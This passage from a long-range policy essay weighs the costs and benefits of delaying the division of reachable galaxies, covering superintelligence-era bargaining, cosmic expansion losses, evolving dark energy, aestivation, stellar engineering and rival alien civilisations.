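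Later leaders could also ignore excellent advice. Officials already choose advisers partly for loyalty or shared politics, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think leaders might accept only the superintelligent advice that appeals to them. There is some evidence that AI can help people reason better. In one experiment the paper mentions, short conversations with the language model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But persuading a government to give up half its galaxies is probably harder than correcting someone about a conspiracy theory.

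People may avoid moral arguments whose conclusions they would dislike, as MacAskill has also warned. Goldstein and Salib reply that avoiding arguments makes a belief harder to spread. Someone who retreats to the desert to protect a belief may die without passing it on, but going out to preach it risks meeting a better argument. If open discussion tends to favour true ideas over merely catchy ones, people should improve over time.

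That reply works much better on Earth than it would after a division of space. The owner of a distant galaxy could have all the energy they wanted and never need to speak to an outsider. Early division would therefore make it easy for people to isolate themselves before they had finished arguing. A reserve would keep more people exposed to one another's criticism, although it would also keep rival groups closer together, which would make it easier for them to fight.

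People might still disagree after reflection. Two groups could think carefully for a thousand years, make no mistakes that either could point out to the other, and still want opposite things. They would then have to divide space between them, much as they could have done at the start. Waiting would have shown them that their disagreement was lasting, which would help them decide whether to share a galaxy or take separate ones, but it would also have exposed them to a thousand years of risk.

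"Worse" is also hard to define. A participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argues that the dispute with Hanson comes down to a difference in values, because Hanson does not particularly want the distant future to be good by present standards. Many delegates at a 1925 conference would have seen the end of the European empires as a decline. Anyone who wants a reserve must therefore accept that later people may use it in ways that would shock us. But we can reasonably worry about how their values changed. The change is a reason to have waited if people reached it through argument, but not if a dictator or an advertiser engineered it.

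Goldstein and Salib doubt that the future depends on moral progress, since markets give people what they want even when everyone is selfish. On that view, learning more ethics adds little to the value of waiting. But they concede that the argument treats welfare as getting what one wants, and that permanently fixing the wrong values would be more worrying if a good life also depends on particular things such as friendship or art.

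### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The present has one advantage over any better-informed future, which is that nobody yet knows who will be powerful. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people could find fair rules by imagining that they did not know their own place in society, a device known as the veil of ignorance. RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022) argues that space offers a real version of this. No one knows which country or company will first make money from mining in space. If someone had already found platinum on the Moon in 1966, the diplomats who drafted the Outer Space Treaty would have argued for rules that favored their own countries' miners.

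MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the race for superintelligence. The United States and China could each promise now that, if it wins, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make such a promise.

The guarantee and the gamble yield the same amount on average, so the argument depends on the first fifth being worth more than any later fifth. Suppose a country's satisfaction rose with the square root of its share. A guaranteed 20% would then give it 45% of its maximum satisfaction, while the gamble would give it only 20% on average. This square-root relationship seems about right for a government that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich. Someone who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible might value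 every galaxy equally, and would take the gamble if its odds were even slightly better than 20%.

The gains are far off, which may also help because it could make governments generous. As 80,000 Hours explains, any one nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive long enough to enjoy them. Governments might even vote for terms that favour other countries, simply to show they are cooperative.

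Waiting would use up this advantage. While people learn more about ethics and physics, they will also learn who is ahead, and those in front will become less willing to share. If the terms of a reserve were left entirely to later negotiation, people could end up with a much more unequal bargain, even though they would be wiser by then.

One solution is to promise shares early and leave their uses open. A treaty could guarantee each party a percentage of whatever is eventually released from the reserve, without specifying which galaxies it would get, when, or what it could do there. The parties would fix their shares while still unsure who would win. The people who later set the rules of use would know more about digital minds and much else.

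Some rules of use could be permanent from the start. *Carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it is much too soon to divide even the solar system, but people could already start to agree on things nobody should do, such as forcing people to live for ever or designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering. It acknowledges that some of these may be less obvious than they seem. A short list of bans would still leave far more choices open than a complete code would.

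The other rules could expire. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution and law naturally lapses after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and these took effect four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

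The shares themselves should not expire in this way. A 20% guarantee that came up for renewal after superintelligence arrived would protect nobody, because the winner could refuse to renew it. The parties would have to make the guaranteed shares permanent and the detailed rules of use temporary. This is roughly the reverse of handing out galaxies now and letting each owner decide permanently what to do with them.

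Permanent shares would give up some of the value of waiting, since people might later discover claimants whom the treaty had left out. The parties could limit this loss by not promising everything. If they guaranteed 20% each to the United States, China and the rest of the world, 40% would remain for claims nobody can yet assess, including those of any digital minds that turn out to be conscious. But each party would then have to accept a smaller guarantee for the sake of beings that do not exist yet and can offer nothing in return.

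## How much slips out of reach each year

People could take a long time to agree on shares and rules of use, and the reserve would shrink in the meantime, because the expansion of space carries a few more galaxies out of reach each year.

### Why reach has a limit

Cosmologists describe the expansion of the universe with the scale factor, a(t), which is the distance between two far-apart galaxies at time t divided by the distance between them today. It equals 1 now and was about 0.15 when the universe was a billion years old. Ord compares the galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band, where a mark twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity holds planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies together against the stretching. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, a bound collection of 55 galaxies that the expansion will never pull apart.

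For the first seven billion years or so, gravity slowed the expansion of the universe. Since then the expansion has been speeding up. Cosmologists attribute the change to dark energy, whose nature is unknown and which makes up about 69% of the universe's energy. In the standard model, its density stays the same as space grows, while matter thins out. Dark energy therefore increasingly dominates, and eventually distances double every 12 billion years.

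Since ordinary distances keep changing, cosmologists also use comoving distance, which is the ordinary distance divided by the scale factor. On a comoving map the galaxies stay almost still and light slows down. A beam crosses one light-year of the map per year today, and will cross only half a light-year per year once the scale factor reaches 2. When distances double every 12 billion years, light covers half as much of the map in each 12-billion-year period as it did in the one before. Such a series has a finite sum, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. The furthest that light leaving today can ever get is:

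Reach = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future ≈ 16.5 billion light-years

Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon. People often confuse it with the distance at which galaxies recede faster than light, which is about 14.4 billion light-years. Light can still reach some galaxies beyond that distance, because the expansion carries the light along too. About a third of the affectable universe is already receding faster than light.

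### From light-years to galaxies

A beam sent today crosses one light-year of the comoving map in its first year. A beam sent a year from now misses that stretch, and from then on it crosses the map at exactly the same pace as the first beam, one light-year behind. The reachable radius therefore shrinks by one light-year for each year of delay. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a very small proportional cut in the radius removes three times that proportion of the volume:

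Share lost per year ≈ 3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) = 1 part in 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. Ord's unrounded estimate is that 17.5 billion galaxies are within reach, so the loss is about three galaxies a year. The losses come in clumps, because a whole cluster crosses the boundary at about the same time.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Number of galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
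| One year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 3 |
| A century | 1 in 55 million | 300 |
| A millennium | 1 in 5.5 million | 3,000 |
| A million years | 0.018% | 3 million |
| 100 million years | 1.8% | 300 million |
| A billion years | 17% | 3 billion |

Every row except the last is the yearly loss multiplied by the number of years, which is a good approximation while the radius has hardly changed. Over a billion years it would give 18%. This is slightly too high, because the sphere has less surface to lose as it shrinks, and a year's delay reduces the radius by less than one comoving light-year once the scale factor has grown. The last row corrects for both effects. Ord's own table rounds the billion-year figure to 20% and gives about 80% for a delay of ten billion years.

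After about 150 billion years, nothing outside the Local Group would be within reach. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, get the same date from a rough calculation. The horizon is about 5,000 times as far away as the edge of our local supercluster of galaxies, and expansion driven by dark energy takes about 150 billion years to stretch distances 5,000-fold.

A civilisation with slower craft loses the same share of its reachable galaxies each year. If its craft average a tenth of the speed of light, each year of delay shortens their reach by a tenth of a light-year, and about one galaxy is lost every 300 years. This holds down to about 2% of the speed of light. Below that, craft would cover too small a region for astronomers to treat its galaxies as evenly spread.

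A galaxy that crosses the boundary tonight will remain visible through telescopes, because the light now arriving left it billions of years ago. But no one on Earth will ever see anything that happens there after tonight. Its image will seem to slow down and grow redder and fainter, without ever reaching the moment of crossing.

### Why the share matters more than the count

Three galaxies slip out of reach each year, which amounts to thousands of stars every second. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that people should look at the loss as a proportion of what remains, though he acknowledges that such losses might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste".

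Most of what people could gain by waiting would improve every galaxy they later reached. Suppose the value of the future is N × p × q, where N is the number of galaxies within reach, p is the chance that civilisation survives to settle them, and q is the average value of what it does in each. A year's delay reduces N by one part in 5.5 billion, so it is worthwhile if it raises p or q by a larger proportion. The answer would be the same if N were a thousand times larger, because N cancels out.

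On this reasoning, a wait of a million years, the longest that MacAskill suggested for a long reflection, would make up for the resources lost if it improved the outcome by 0.018%. In the earlier example, waiting raised the expected value of the reserve from 0.6 to 0.8. A million years of cosmic expansion would reduce the 0.8 to 0.79986. Ord concludes that waiting even tens of millions of years might not matter much, though waiting a billion would.

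This loss is small compared with the danger of seizure. If seizure leaves nothing of value, a one in 5.5 billion chance of it each year would do as much expected harm as cosmic expansion does. No holder could plausibly make a reserve that safe, so its designers should worry much more about security than about the resources that expansion puts out of reach.

A century of fruitless quarrelling would still put 300 galaxies out of reach. The formula also assumes that value is proportional to the number of galaxies. People who think the ten-billionth galaxy adds less value than the first have even less reason to hurry, because the galaxies lost would be the ones that add least.

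### The reserve loses first

The boundary of the reachable sphere is moving inward, so every galaxy lost over the next million years will come from the sphere's outermost million light-years. A star 1,000 light-years away will never cross the boundary, because it belongs to the Milky Way. A plan that divides near space and reserves far space therefore reserves the region where the losses occur.

This hardly changes the figures if the first share is the solar system, because the reserve is then practically everything. It matters more if the first owners receive the nearest tenth of reachable space, which extends about 7.7 billion light-years from Earth. On Ord's figures, the boundary of reachable space would take about 13 billion years to shrink to their outermost galaxies. By then the whole reserve would be out of reach, leaving nothing for those counting on a later release, even though the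 first owners would have lost none of their own share. If the first owners also had a say in when to release the reserve, they would have no reason of their own to hurry.

A schedule that works outward from Earth also has to release distant galaxies before they move out of reach. In the plan from the LessWrong reply to *AI 2040*, each shell of the reserve is 1,000 light-years thick. The outermost shell will move out of reach over the next thousand years whatever anyone decides. If people released one shell every thousand years, starting from the nearest, they would meet the shrinking boundary after roughly nine billion years, and about four-fifths of the galaxies would have moved out of reach before being released. If they released one shell a year, they would finish in about 16.5 million years and lose only 0.3%.

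The galaxies at the edge are worth less than nearer ones in some respects. A craft moving at the speed of light could reach half of all the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, but the last few would take longer, and many of today's stars in them would have gone out by the time it arrived. Settlers there could also never send word to Earth, because a signal can return only from galaxies within half the radius of the reachable region, which is an eighth of its volume. A galaxy near the edge would therefore be of no use to an owner on Earth who wanted to trade with it or know what had become of it. Someone who wanted good lives to exist there, whether or not anyone on Earth heard about them, might still consider losing the galaxy serious.

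Dividing the reserve early would not by itself save these galaxies. If a treaty gave every reachable galaxy an owner tomorrow, the owners would keep losing three a year until they launched craft. Those craft could in principle leave for the edge of the reachable region before anyone had decided who should own what they found.

### A faster craft or an earlier start

Waiting could also increase the number of galaxies within reach, if it gave engineers time to build faster craft. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how far self-replicating probes could travel at three speeds. In their model, the difficulty is stopping, because a probe has to carry the fuel to brake at its destination, and a faster probe needs more powerful fuel.

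| Speed at launch | Energy source for braking | Greatest distance (billion light-years) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | Matter and antimatter | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |

At half the speed of light, Ord's rule of proportion would give a distance of more than eight billion light-years, about twice the figure in the table. The table's figure is lower because it assumes that probes coast, and the expansion of the universe gradually slows anything that coasts. Ord assumes that travellers fire their engines again along the way, perhaps by stopping at one galaxy after another. A civilisation that could make such stops would reach many more galaxies with the same engines.

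Armstrong argues from these figures that research should come before departure. A probe bound for a distant galaxy flies for billions of years, so a small gain in speed can add more distance than a much earlier start. If a million years of research made probes 0.1% faster, the delay would shorten their reach by 0.006%, but the extra speed would extend it by at least 0.1%. If the research took 16 million years, the gain and loss would roughly cancel out. Larger improvements could justify far longer waits. Probes that left at 99% of light speed after a delay of five billion years would reach about twice as many galaxies as probes that left today at 80%. Armstrong makes an exception for the closest galaxies, which a slower probe could reach before the research was finished.

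So far this section has treated humanity as a single traveller, but countries may compete with one another. If one country launches probes at 95% of light speed and another waits a million years to launch at 99%, the later probes overtake the earlier ones about 24 million light-years from Earth. The country that waited therefore arrives first at nearly everything beyond the Local Group and some of its neighbours.

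But the patient country would have to launch from inside territory that its rival had controlled for most of a million years. The rival could refuse passage, attack the launch sites or steal the design of the faster engine. It could also use the resources of many more stars to build its own engines. Each country therefore has a reason to leave as soon as it can, even if both know they would reach more by waiting. Armstrong's argument supports a reserve only if an agreement can stop everyone from leaving early.

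Early settlement could also speed up the research by supplying more energy and more minds. That is a reasonable argument for opening nearby stars, but a weak one for opening other galaxies. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so researchers here would wait at least five million years for the first results from a laboratory there. A first share that included part of the Milky Way would provide most of the same help much sooner.

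### If dark energy is changing

The figures so far assume that the density of dark energy stays constant forever. Krauss and Starkman give a general condition for a universe whose dominant component falls in density as a⁻ⁿ, where a is the scale factor. The exponent n is 0 for constant dark energy and 3 for ordinary matter, which spreads through eight times the volume when all distances double. The region within reach is finite if n stays below 2, which makes expansion accelerate, and unlimited if n is 2 or more.

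Ord expresses the same threshold using w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, where n = 3(1 + w). Constant dark energy therefore has w = −1, and the dividing line is w = −⅓. A modest change in dark energy would therefore make little difference, and only a large and lasting one would remove the horizon.

The main evidence that dark energy is changing comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona, which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing between galaxies, which astronomers use to measure how much space has stretched at different times. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) explains that the map traces dark energy's influence over the past 11 billion years. The results suggest that dark energy has recently been weakening, though the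 universe's expansion is still accelerating.

Physicists express the strength of such evidence in sigmas. A discrepancy of 3 sigma would arise by chance about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually want 5 sigma, a chance of less than one in a million, before they announce a discovery. According to *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026), data from DESI's first release in 2024, combined with the cosmic microwave background (the oldest light in the universe) and supernovae, conflicted with constant dark energy at 2.5, 3.5 or 3.9 sigma, depending on the supernova catalogue. After the second release in 2025, the highest figure rose to 4.2, according to *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026).

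The supernova data turned out to be the weak point. When the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated its catalogue, the significance fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) therefore gives more weight to the 3.1 sigma from DESI and the microwave background without supernovae. DESI's galaxy measurements alone show no strong preference. In 2026, the DESI team added better measurements of very distant gas, which reduced the figure without supernovae to 2.7 sigma.

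Experts still disagree about whether dark energy is changing. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe is expanding differently from what the standard model predicts. George Efstathiou, a cosmologist at Cambridge, is confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) argues that successive DESI results are not independent confirmations, because each release repeats the same test on a larger version of the same data. It also cites a comparison of the two models that slightly favours constant dark energy.

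Other surveys have not settled whether dark energy is changing. Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) reports further support for a change. But a member of the Dark Energy Survey, quoted in Nordita's *Dark Energy Survey scientists release new analysis of how the universe expands*, says that both models fit the observations "well, but not perfectly". In 2025, a team at Yonsei University in Seoul made the more radical claim that expansion has already stopped accelerating. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls that a false alarm.

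If dark energy changed, a year's delay would still shorten the reachable distance by one comoving light-year, because that loss depends only on the present scale of space. But the total distance that light has left to travel would change. The share of the reachable volume lost each year is three light-years divided by that distance, so the share falls if the distance is greater than 16.5 billion light-years and rises if it is smaller.

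*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes three possible futures in light of the DESI results. In one, dark energy fades almost to nothing and matter dominates again. Wang (2025), in *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI*, extends the formula that best fits the data and also finds that matter dominates in the far future. In the model of *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026), acceleration stops between 27 and 92 billion years from now and the event horizon disappears. Waiting would then put no galaxy permanently out of reach, but every arrival would be later and more stars would have burned out by then. The wide range of dates shows how weakly a fit to past expansion constrains the distant future.

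Even without a horizon, people would have limited resources. Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of energy in any universe that expands for ever. Ord adds that matter may decay before travellers reach it, and that they would eventually meet other civilisations expanding towards them.

In the second future, dark energy recovers its strength and eventually tears everything apart. In the third, its density becomes negative, and the universe stops expanding and collapses. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) fits one such model to the data and finds a 93.8% probability that the density would eventually turn negative. This figure assumes the model and its starting assumptions, so it is not the overall probability that the universe will collapse.

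Either ending would increase the loss from delay if it came soon enough. For a million-year wait to put 1% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, the universe would have to end in roughly 300 million years, leaving light only about 300 million light-years to travel. Even then, waiting a century would lose one in a million of the reachable galaxies. A fixed end would also limit how long anyone could use a galaxy after reaching it, so each year of waiting would be a year of use lost in every galaxy, including the nearest.

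The dispute about dark energy therefore makes no practical difference to a wait of a few centuries. It matters for plans spanning hundreds of millions of years, but people don't need to make those yet. According to *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, further DESI measurements and better checks on the supernovae should clarify whether the evidence for a change holds up. If that took another five years, about 15 more galaxies would move out of reach under the standard model.

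## What is used up in regions left alone

Galaxies that remain within reach also lose energy while nobody uses them, because their stars keep shining and almost all of the light escapes into empty space. How much this matters depends on what people could eventually do with a star.

### Starlight

A star shines by turning a little of its mass into energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a star like the Sun radiates away only 0.068% of its mass over its ten-billion-year life, or about one part in 15 trillion a year. This loss would be tiny for someone who could turn any kind of matter into energy, perhaps by dropping it slowly into small black holes and collecting the radiation they give off. The expansion of space removes a share of the reserve about 2,700 times as large each year.

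Nobody knows how to build such a machine, so a civilisation might have to rely on nuclear fusion. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass as energy. A Sun-like star fuses only about a tenth of its material before it begins to die. Engineers who could take the star apart and fuse the rest themselves would lose about one part in 70 billion of its hydrogen every year they left it alone.

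People who could only surround stars with collectors would lose the most by waiting. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years into a ten-billion-year life, so each year it gives off about one part in 5.4 billion of its remaining light. Smaller stars burn much more slowly. A star a fifth as massive as the Sun lasts about 560 billion years, according to the formula for stellar lifetimes used in *Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018).

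| What people can use | Share lost per year | Share lost in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mass of a Sun-like star | 1 in 15 trillion | 1 in 15 million |
| All its hydrogen, in fusion reactors | 1 in 70 billion | 1 in 70,000 |
| The light the Sun has left to give | 1 in 5.4 billion | 1 in 5,400 |
| The light of a new star a fifth as massive | 1 in 560 billion | 1 in 560,000 |

The Sun's remaining supply of light shrinks at almost exactly the same rate as galaxies move out of reach. For people who depended on light from Sun-like stars, a million-year wait would therefore have to improve the outcome by about 0.04% to be worthwhile, instead of the 0.018% required by expansion alone. This estimate would not hold for a wait of several billion years, because most of today's Sun-like stars would burn out before it ended.

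Some matter also becomes harder to use. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that about 2.5% of the material that forms stars ends up in black holes, and that winds of gas may carry a few per cent out of large galaxies. In their inventory of a typical supercluster, stars make up less than 1% of the mass and dark matter, the invisible material that holds galaxies together, about 85%. These losses would therefore matter little if people learned to draw energy from dark matter.

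### Ten trillion lives a second

These proportions are tiny, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) showed in *Astronomical Waste* how large the loss looks when counted in human lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ of them. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

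Bostrom also gives a figure for readers who doubt that a simulated person would be a person. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would mean forgoing more than ten trillion lives.

Both figures treat the lives missed during a delay as permanently lost. That is correct if stars burn their fuel at the same rate whether or not anyone is using them. If people could store a star's matter and use it later, waiting would postpone most of those lives rather than prevent them.

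Bostrom concludes that even on the factory view, people should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. If the galaxies stay usable for at least a billion years, reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since 1% of a billion is ten million.

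The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living. It also assumes that more good lives are better, with no limit that we are close to reaching, and that a life in the distant future counts for about as much as one today. Bostrom shows that some of these assumptions can be relaxed. For example, the argument still holds if part of what matters is variety, which might stop growing as the population rises, provided that some other important part keeps growing.

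Many people reject these assumptions, but they also have less reason to mind the delay. The lives forgone each second are a reason to hurry only for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, and that person should care even more about whether those good lives will ever exist.

This doesn't settle whether to have a reserve, because a reserve could raise or lower the risk. Bostrom defines failure as anything that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become, which might include a disastrous early division as well as extinction. If a reserve prevented such a division, that would justify a very long wait. But if guarding the reserve made a catastrophe one percentage point more likely, it would do more harm than a delay of ten million years.

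### Whether energy is worth more later

Sandberg and colleagues argue that waiting could enormously increase what people get from the same resources. They reached the idea by asking what the best possible outcome for a civilisation would be, and they offer it as one possible explanation of why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations might be sleeping until the universe cools, as some animals sleep through hot summers in what biologists call aestivation.

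The argument rests on Landauer's principle, which is that erasing one bit of information requires at least kT ln 2 of energy. Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the computer's waste heat. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, so that it can retrace its steps, but it still has to erase bits to keep correcting errors.

The coldest surroundings available to everyone are the faint radiation left over from the early universe, now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. It will cool for another 1.4 trillion years or so, until it reaches its minimum of roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The same amount of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth could power more computing at that temperature than the whole observable universe could today.

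They do not expect anyone to achieve the full gain. At the lowest temperatures, a computer the size of a supercluster would need 100 quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from erasing a single bit. They consider a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero more realistic, and the universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. Waiting until then would still multiply the computing from each unit of energy by about 300 million. If they were right, leaving the reserve idle would be the best use of it, at least for people who mainly wanted computing.

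Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that this misidentifies the scarce resource. Bennett helped found the physics of computation, and Hanson is the critic of the long reflection. They argue that computers use up negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of complete disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

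Suppose a civilisation has a hot block and a cold block. An ideal engine can use the heat flowing between them to power the erasures, and push the resulting disorder into the cold block, until both reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends on the starting difference between the blocks and not on the temperature of the sky, so waiting for the sky to cool does not increase it.

Sandberg and colleagues had assumed, in effect, that a computer could dump its disorder only into the sky. Bennett and colleagues accept that this would eventually be true. If a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it to one temperature, the only temperature difference left to exploit would be between that matter and the sky, and waiting would bring large gains. But the present universe is full of hot stars and cold gas, and nobody is close to using them up. Bennett and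 colleagues add that a more realistic model of the radiation might undermine both their own argument and the one they criticise.

The reply removes the main physical reason to think that a reserve gains value by sitting idle. A star that nobody controls radiates entropy into space, and no one can recover the negentropy lost this way. In a blog post about the reply, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that a computer uses less negentropy per operation when it runs more slowly. This favours starting early and running slowly, but the reason to start early is weak on the scale of a few thousand years, because so little of a star burns away in that time.

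### Gathering stars or moving to them

Owners who started early might also be able to keep stars that the expansion of space would otherwise carry out of reach. Hooper proposes that a civilisation spread outwards from the Local Group, surround stars with collectors and use each star's light to propel it back. Once the stars were close enough, gravity would hold them there permanently.

The best stars to collect have between a fifth of the Sun's mass and the same mass as the Sun. Heavier stars would mostly burn out on the way, and lighter ones would produce too little power to outrun the expansion of the universe. If the stars travelled at up to 10% of the speed of light, the civilisation could collect them from up to about 210 million light-years away. Hooper estimates that in 30 billion years the Local Group would then have several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise.

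That estimate assumes that all the energy in a star's light can go into moving it. Mirrors that reflected the light in one direction would bring a Sun-like star to only about 0.007% of the speed of light after a billion years, compared with 1.2% in Hooper's calculation. To reach the higher speed, engineers would have to expel part of the star as propellant, and Hooper does not explain how they would do this.

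Loeb, an astronomer at Harvard, objects in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) that no known technology can move stars and that Sun-like stars would not last into the very distant future. He proposes moving people instead. Gravity has already gathered some regions into clusters, each with as much matter as a thousand Milky Ways, and the expansion of the universe will never pull these apart. The nearest, Virgo, is about 50 million light-years away, and its smallest stars could supply energy for up to ten trillion years.

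Neither plan gives a strong reason to hurry. The region Hooper's civilisation could harvest is only about one part in 470,000 of the reachable universe by volume, and many of the region's stars will shine for tens of billions of years. Loeb's travellers have even more time, because they could leave for Virgo roughly 20 billion years from now and still get there at an average of 1% of the speed of light.

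The plans do affect what the rules of a reserve should cover. Hooper's programme would strip tens of thousands of galaxies of their most useful stars, so if a treaty banned settlement but overlooked engineering, whoever owned the Local Group could take much of the nearby reserve. Loeb's point about clusters means that equal volumes of space are not equally valuable. Virgo contains a thousand galaxies' worth of matter that would stay together permanently, while a thousand scattered galaxies would drift apart.

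### Other civilisations

A human agreement to leave space alone would not bind aliens. Bostrom notes that the larger a region is, the less sure we can be that it will still be empty when we arrive. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, try to estimate when we would meet aliens.

They model what they call "grabby" civilisations, which spread at a constant speed, visibly change the space they take and stop only when they meet one another. The model needs three numbers:

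- **How the chance of a new civilisation grows with time.** If intelligent life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance that it has appeared by time t rises as tⁿ. They use events in Earth's history to estimate n, with 6 as their middle value.
- **How common such civilisations are.** They assume that humanity's date is a fairly typical one for a civilisation that might become grabby.
- **How fast they spread.** We see no alien territory in the sky. If aliens spread slowly, we would probably see some, but if they move at more than about half the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does. Most observers who still have a sky to look at would then see nothing.

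"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding alien civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

Their model allows a rough calculation of what delay would cost. Suppose that we and our neighbours spread at the same speed, and would meet after a time T if we left today. If we leave later by a time d, the meeting point moves towards us by half the distance we could have covered in d. Ignoring the expansion of space and assuming neighbours at the same distance on every side, the loss is:

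Share of our territory lost ≈ (3 ÷ 2) × (d ÷ T)

A million-year wait would therefore lose us 0.75% of our territory if the meeting with rivals is 200 million years away, and 0.075% if it is two billion years away. These losses are about 4 to 40 times the loss from expansion, so rivals could be the largest physical source of loss from waiting. A century's delay would still lose us less than a millionth of our territory.

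The evidence that aliens exist is indirect. Hanson and colleagues rely on the idea that life on Earth had to pass through several very unlikely steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the assumptions behind that idea and proposes an alternative in which something like humans was a more predictable outcome, but it does not claim to refute the original. Researchers also disagree about whether we would notice aliens. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that the lack of visible alien territory does not rule out machines that spread quietly. If such machines exist, they could be expanding more slowly than Hanson and colleagues think, and we might already be looking at their territory.

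Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves out the unlikely steps and asks how many galaxies would have to launch self-copying machines to fill the universe. If the machines travel at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if about one galaxy in a million had launched them. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Either such launches are therefore extremely rare, or we live in one of the gaps the machines have not reached.

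Which of these is more likely depends on how we should reason from our own existence. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, runs a similar model under two competing theories. One treats us as a random draw from all the observers who might have existed, which favours a crowded universe and makes rivals within our future reach almost certain. If we are instead a random draw from the observers who actually exist, as the other theory holds, the model gives about an 85% chance that no rivals are within reach. That figure depends heavily on whether life can develop around small, long-lived stars. Philosophers have not agreed on which theory is right, so nobody can reliably estimate the danger.

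If aliens take part of the reserve, we lose it, but the world as a whole may not be worse off. The aliens might fill those galaxies with lives as good as any that humans would have created, or with misery. Someone who cares about good lives wherever they occur would need to know which before deciding how much to sacrifice to get there first.

### People who cannot wait

Everyone alive today could die before a long reflection ends. Bostrom considers the view that we have duties only to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and none to create additional happy people. On this view, the trillions of lives forgone each second don't matter, and the concern is whether people now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space. Bostrom thinks we should give them at least a 1% chance of doing so, since medical advances might stop ageing. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the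 danger of moving too fast against the deaths from old age that faster progress would prevent.

That is a reason not to halt technology for centuries, but medical progress does not require resources from other galaxies. On Bostrom's estimates of computing power, the Sun's output divided among eight billion people would let each person run about a million billion human minds. Even someone who hoped to live for a billion years could wait a million years before needing a second star.

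Others may value the present more. Suppose someone values a benefit 1% less for each year they have to wait for it. A benefit a thousand years away is then worth less than one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today, and anything from another large galaxy, millions of years away, is worth practically nothing. When a treaty closes the distant galaxies to settlement, such a person loses almost nothing except the chance to sell their claim to someone more patient.

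Sandberg and colleagues expect old civilisations to be patient, partly because a mind running on a computer could pause itself and experience a billion-year wait as an instant. But they acknowledge that short-lived individuals might be less patient, and that a civilisation would need strong internal coordination to stop some of its members from starting early. People who care little about the distant future would not miss the reserve, but they would have little reason to defend it and might abandon its rules for a small gain today.

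## How large the first share should be and how the rest is released

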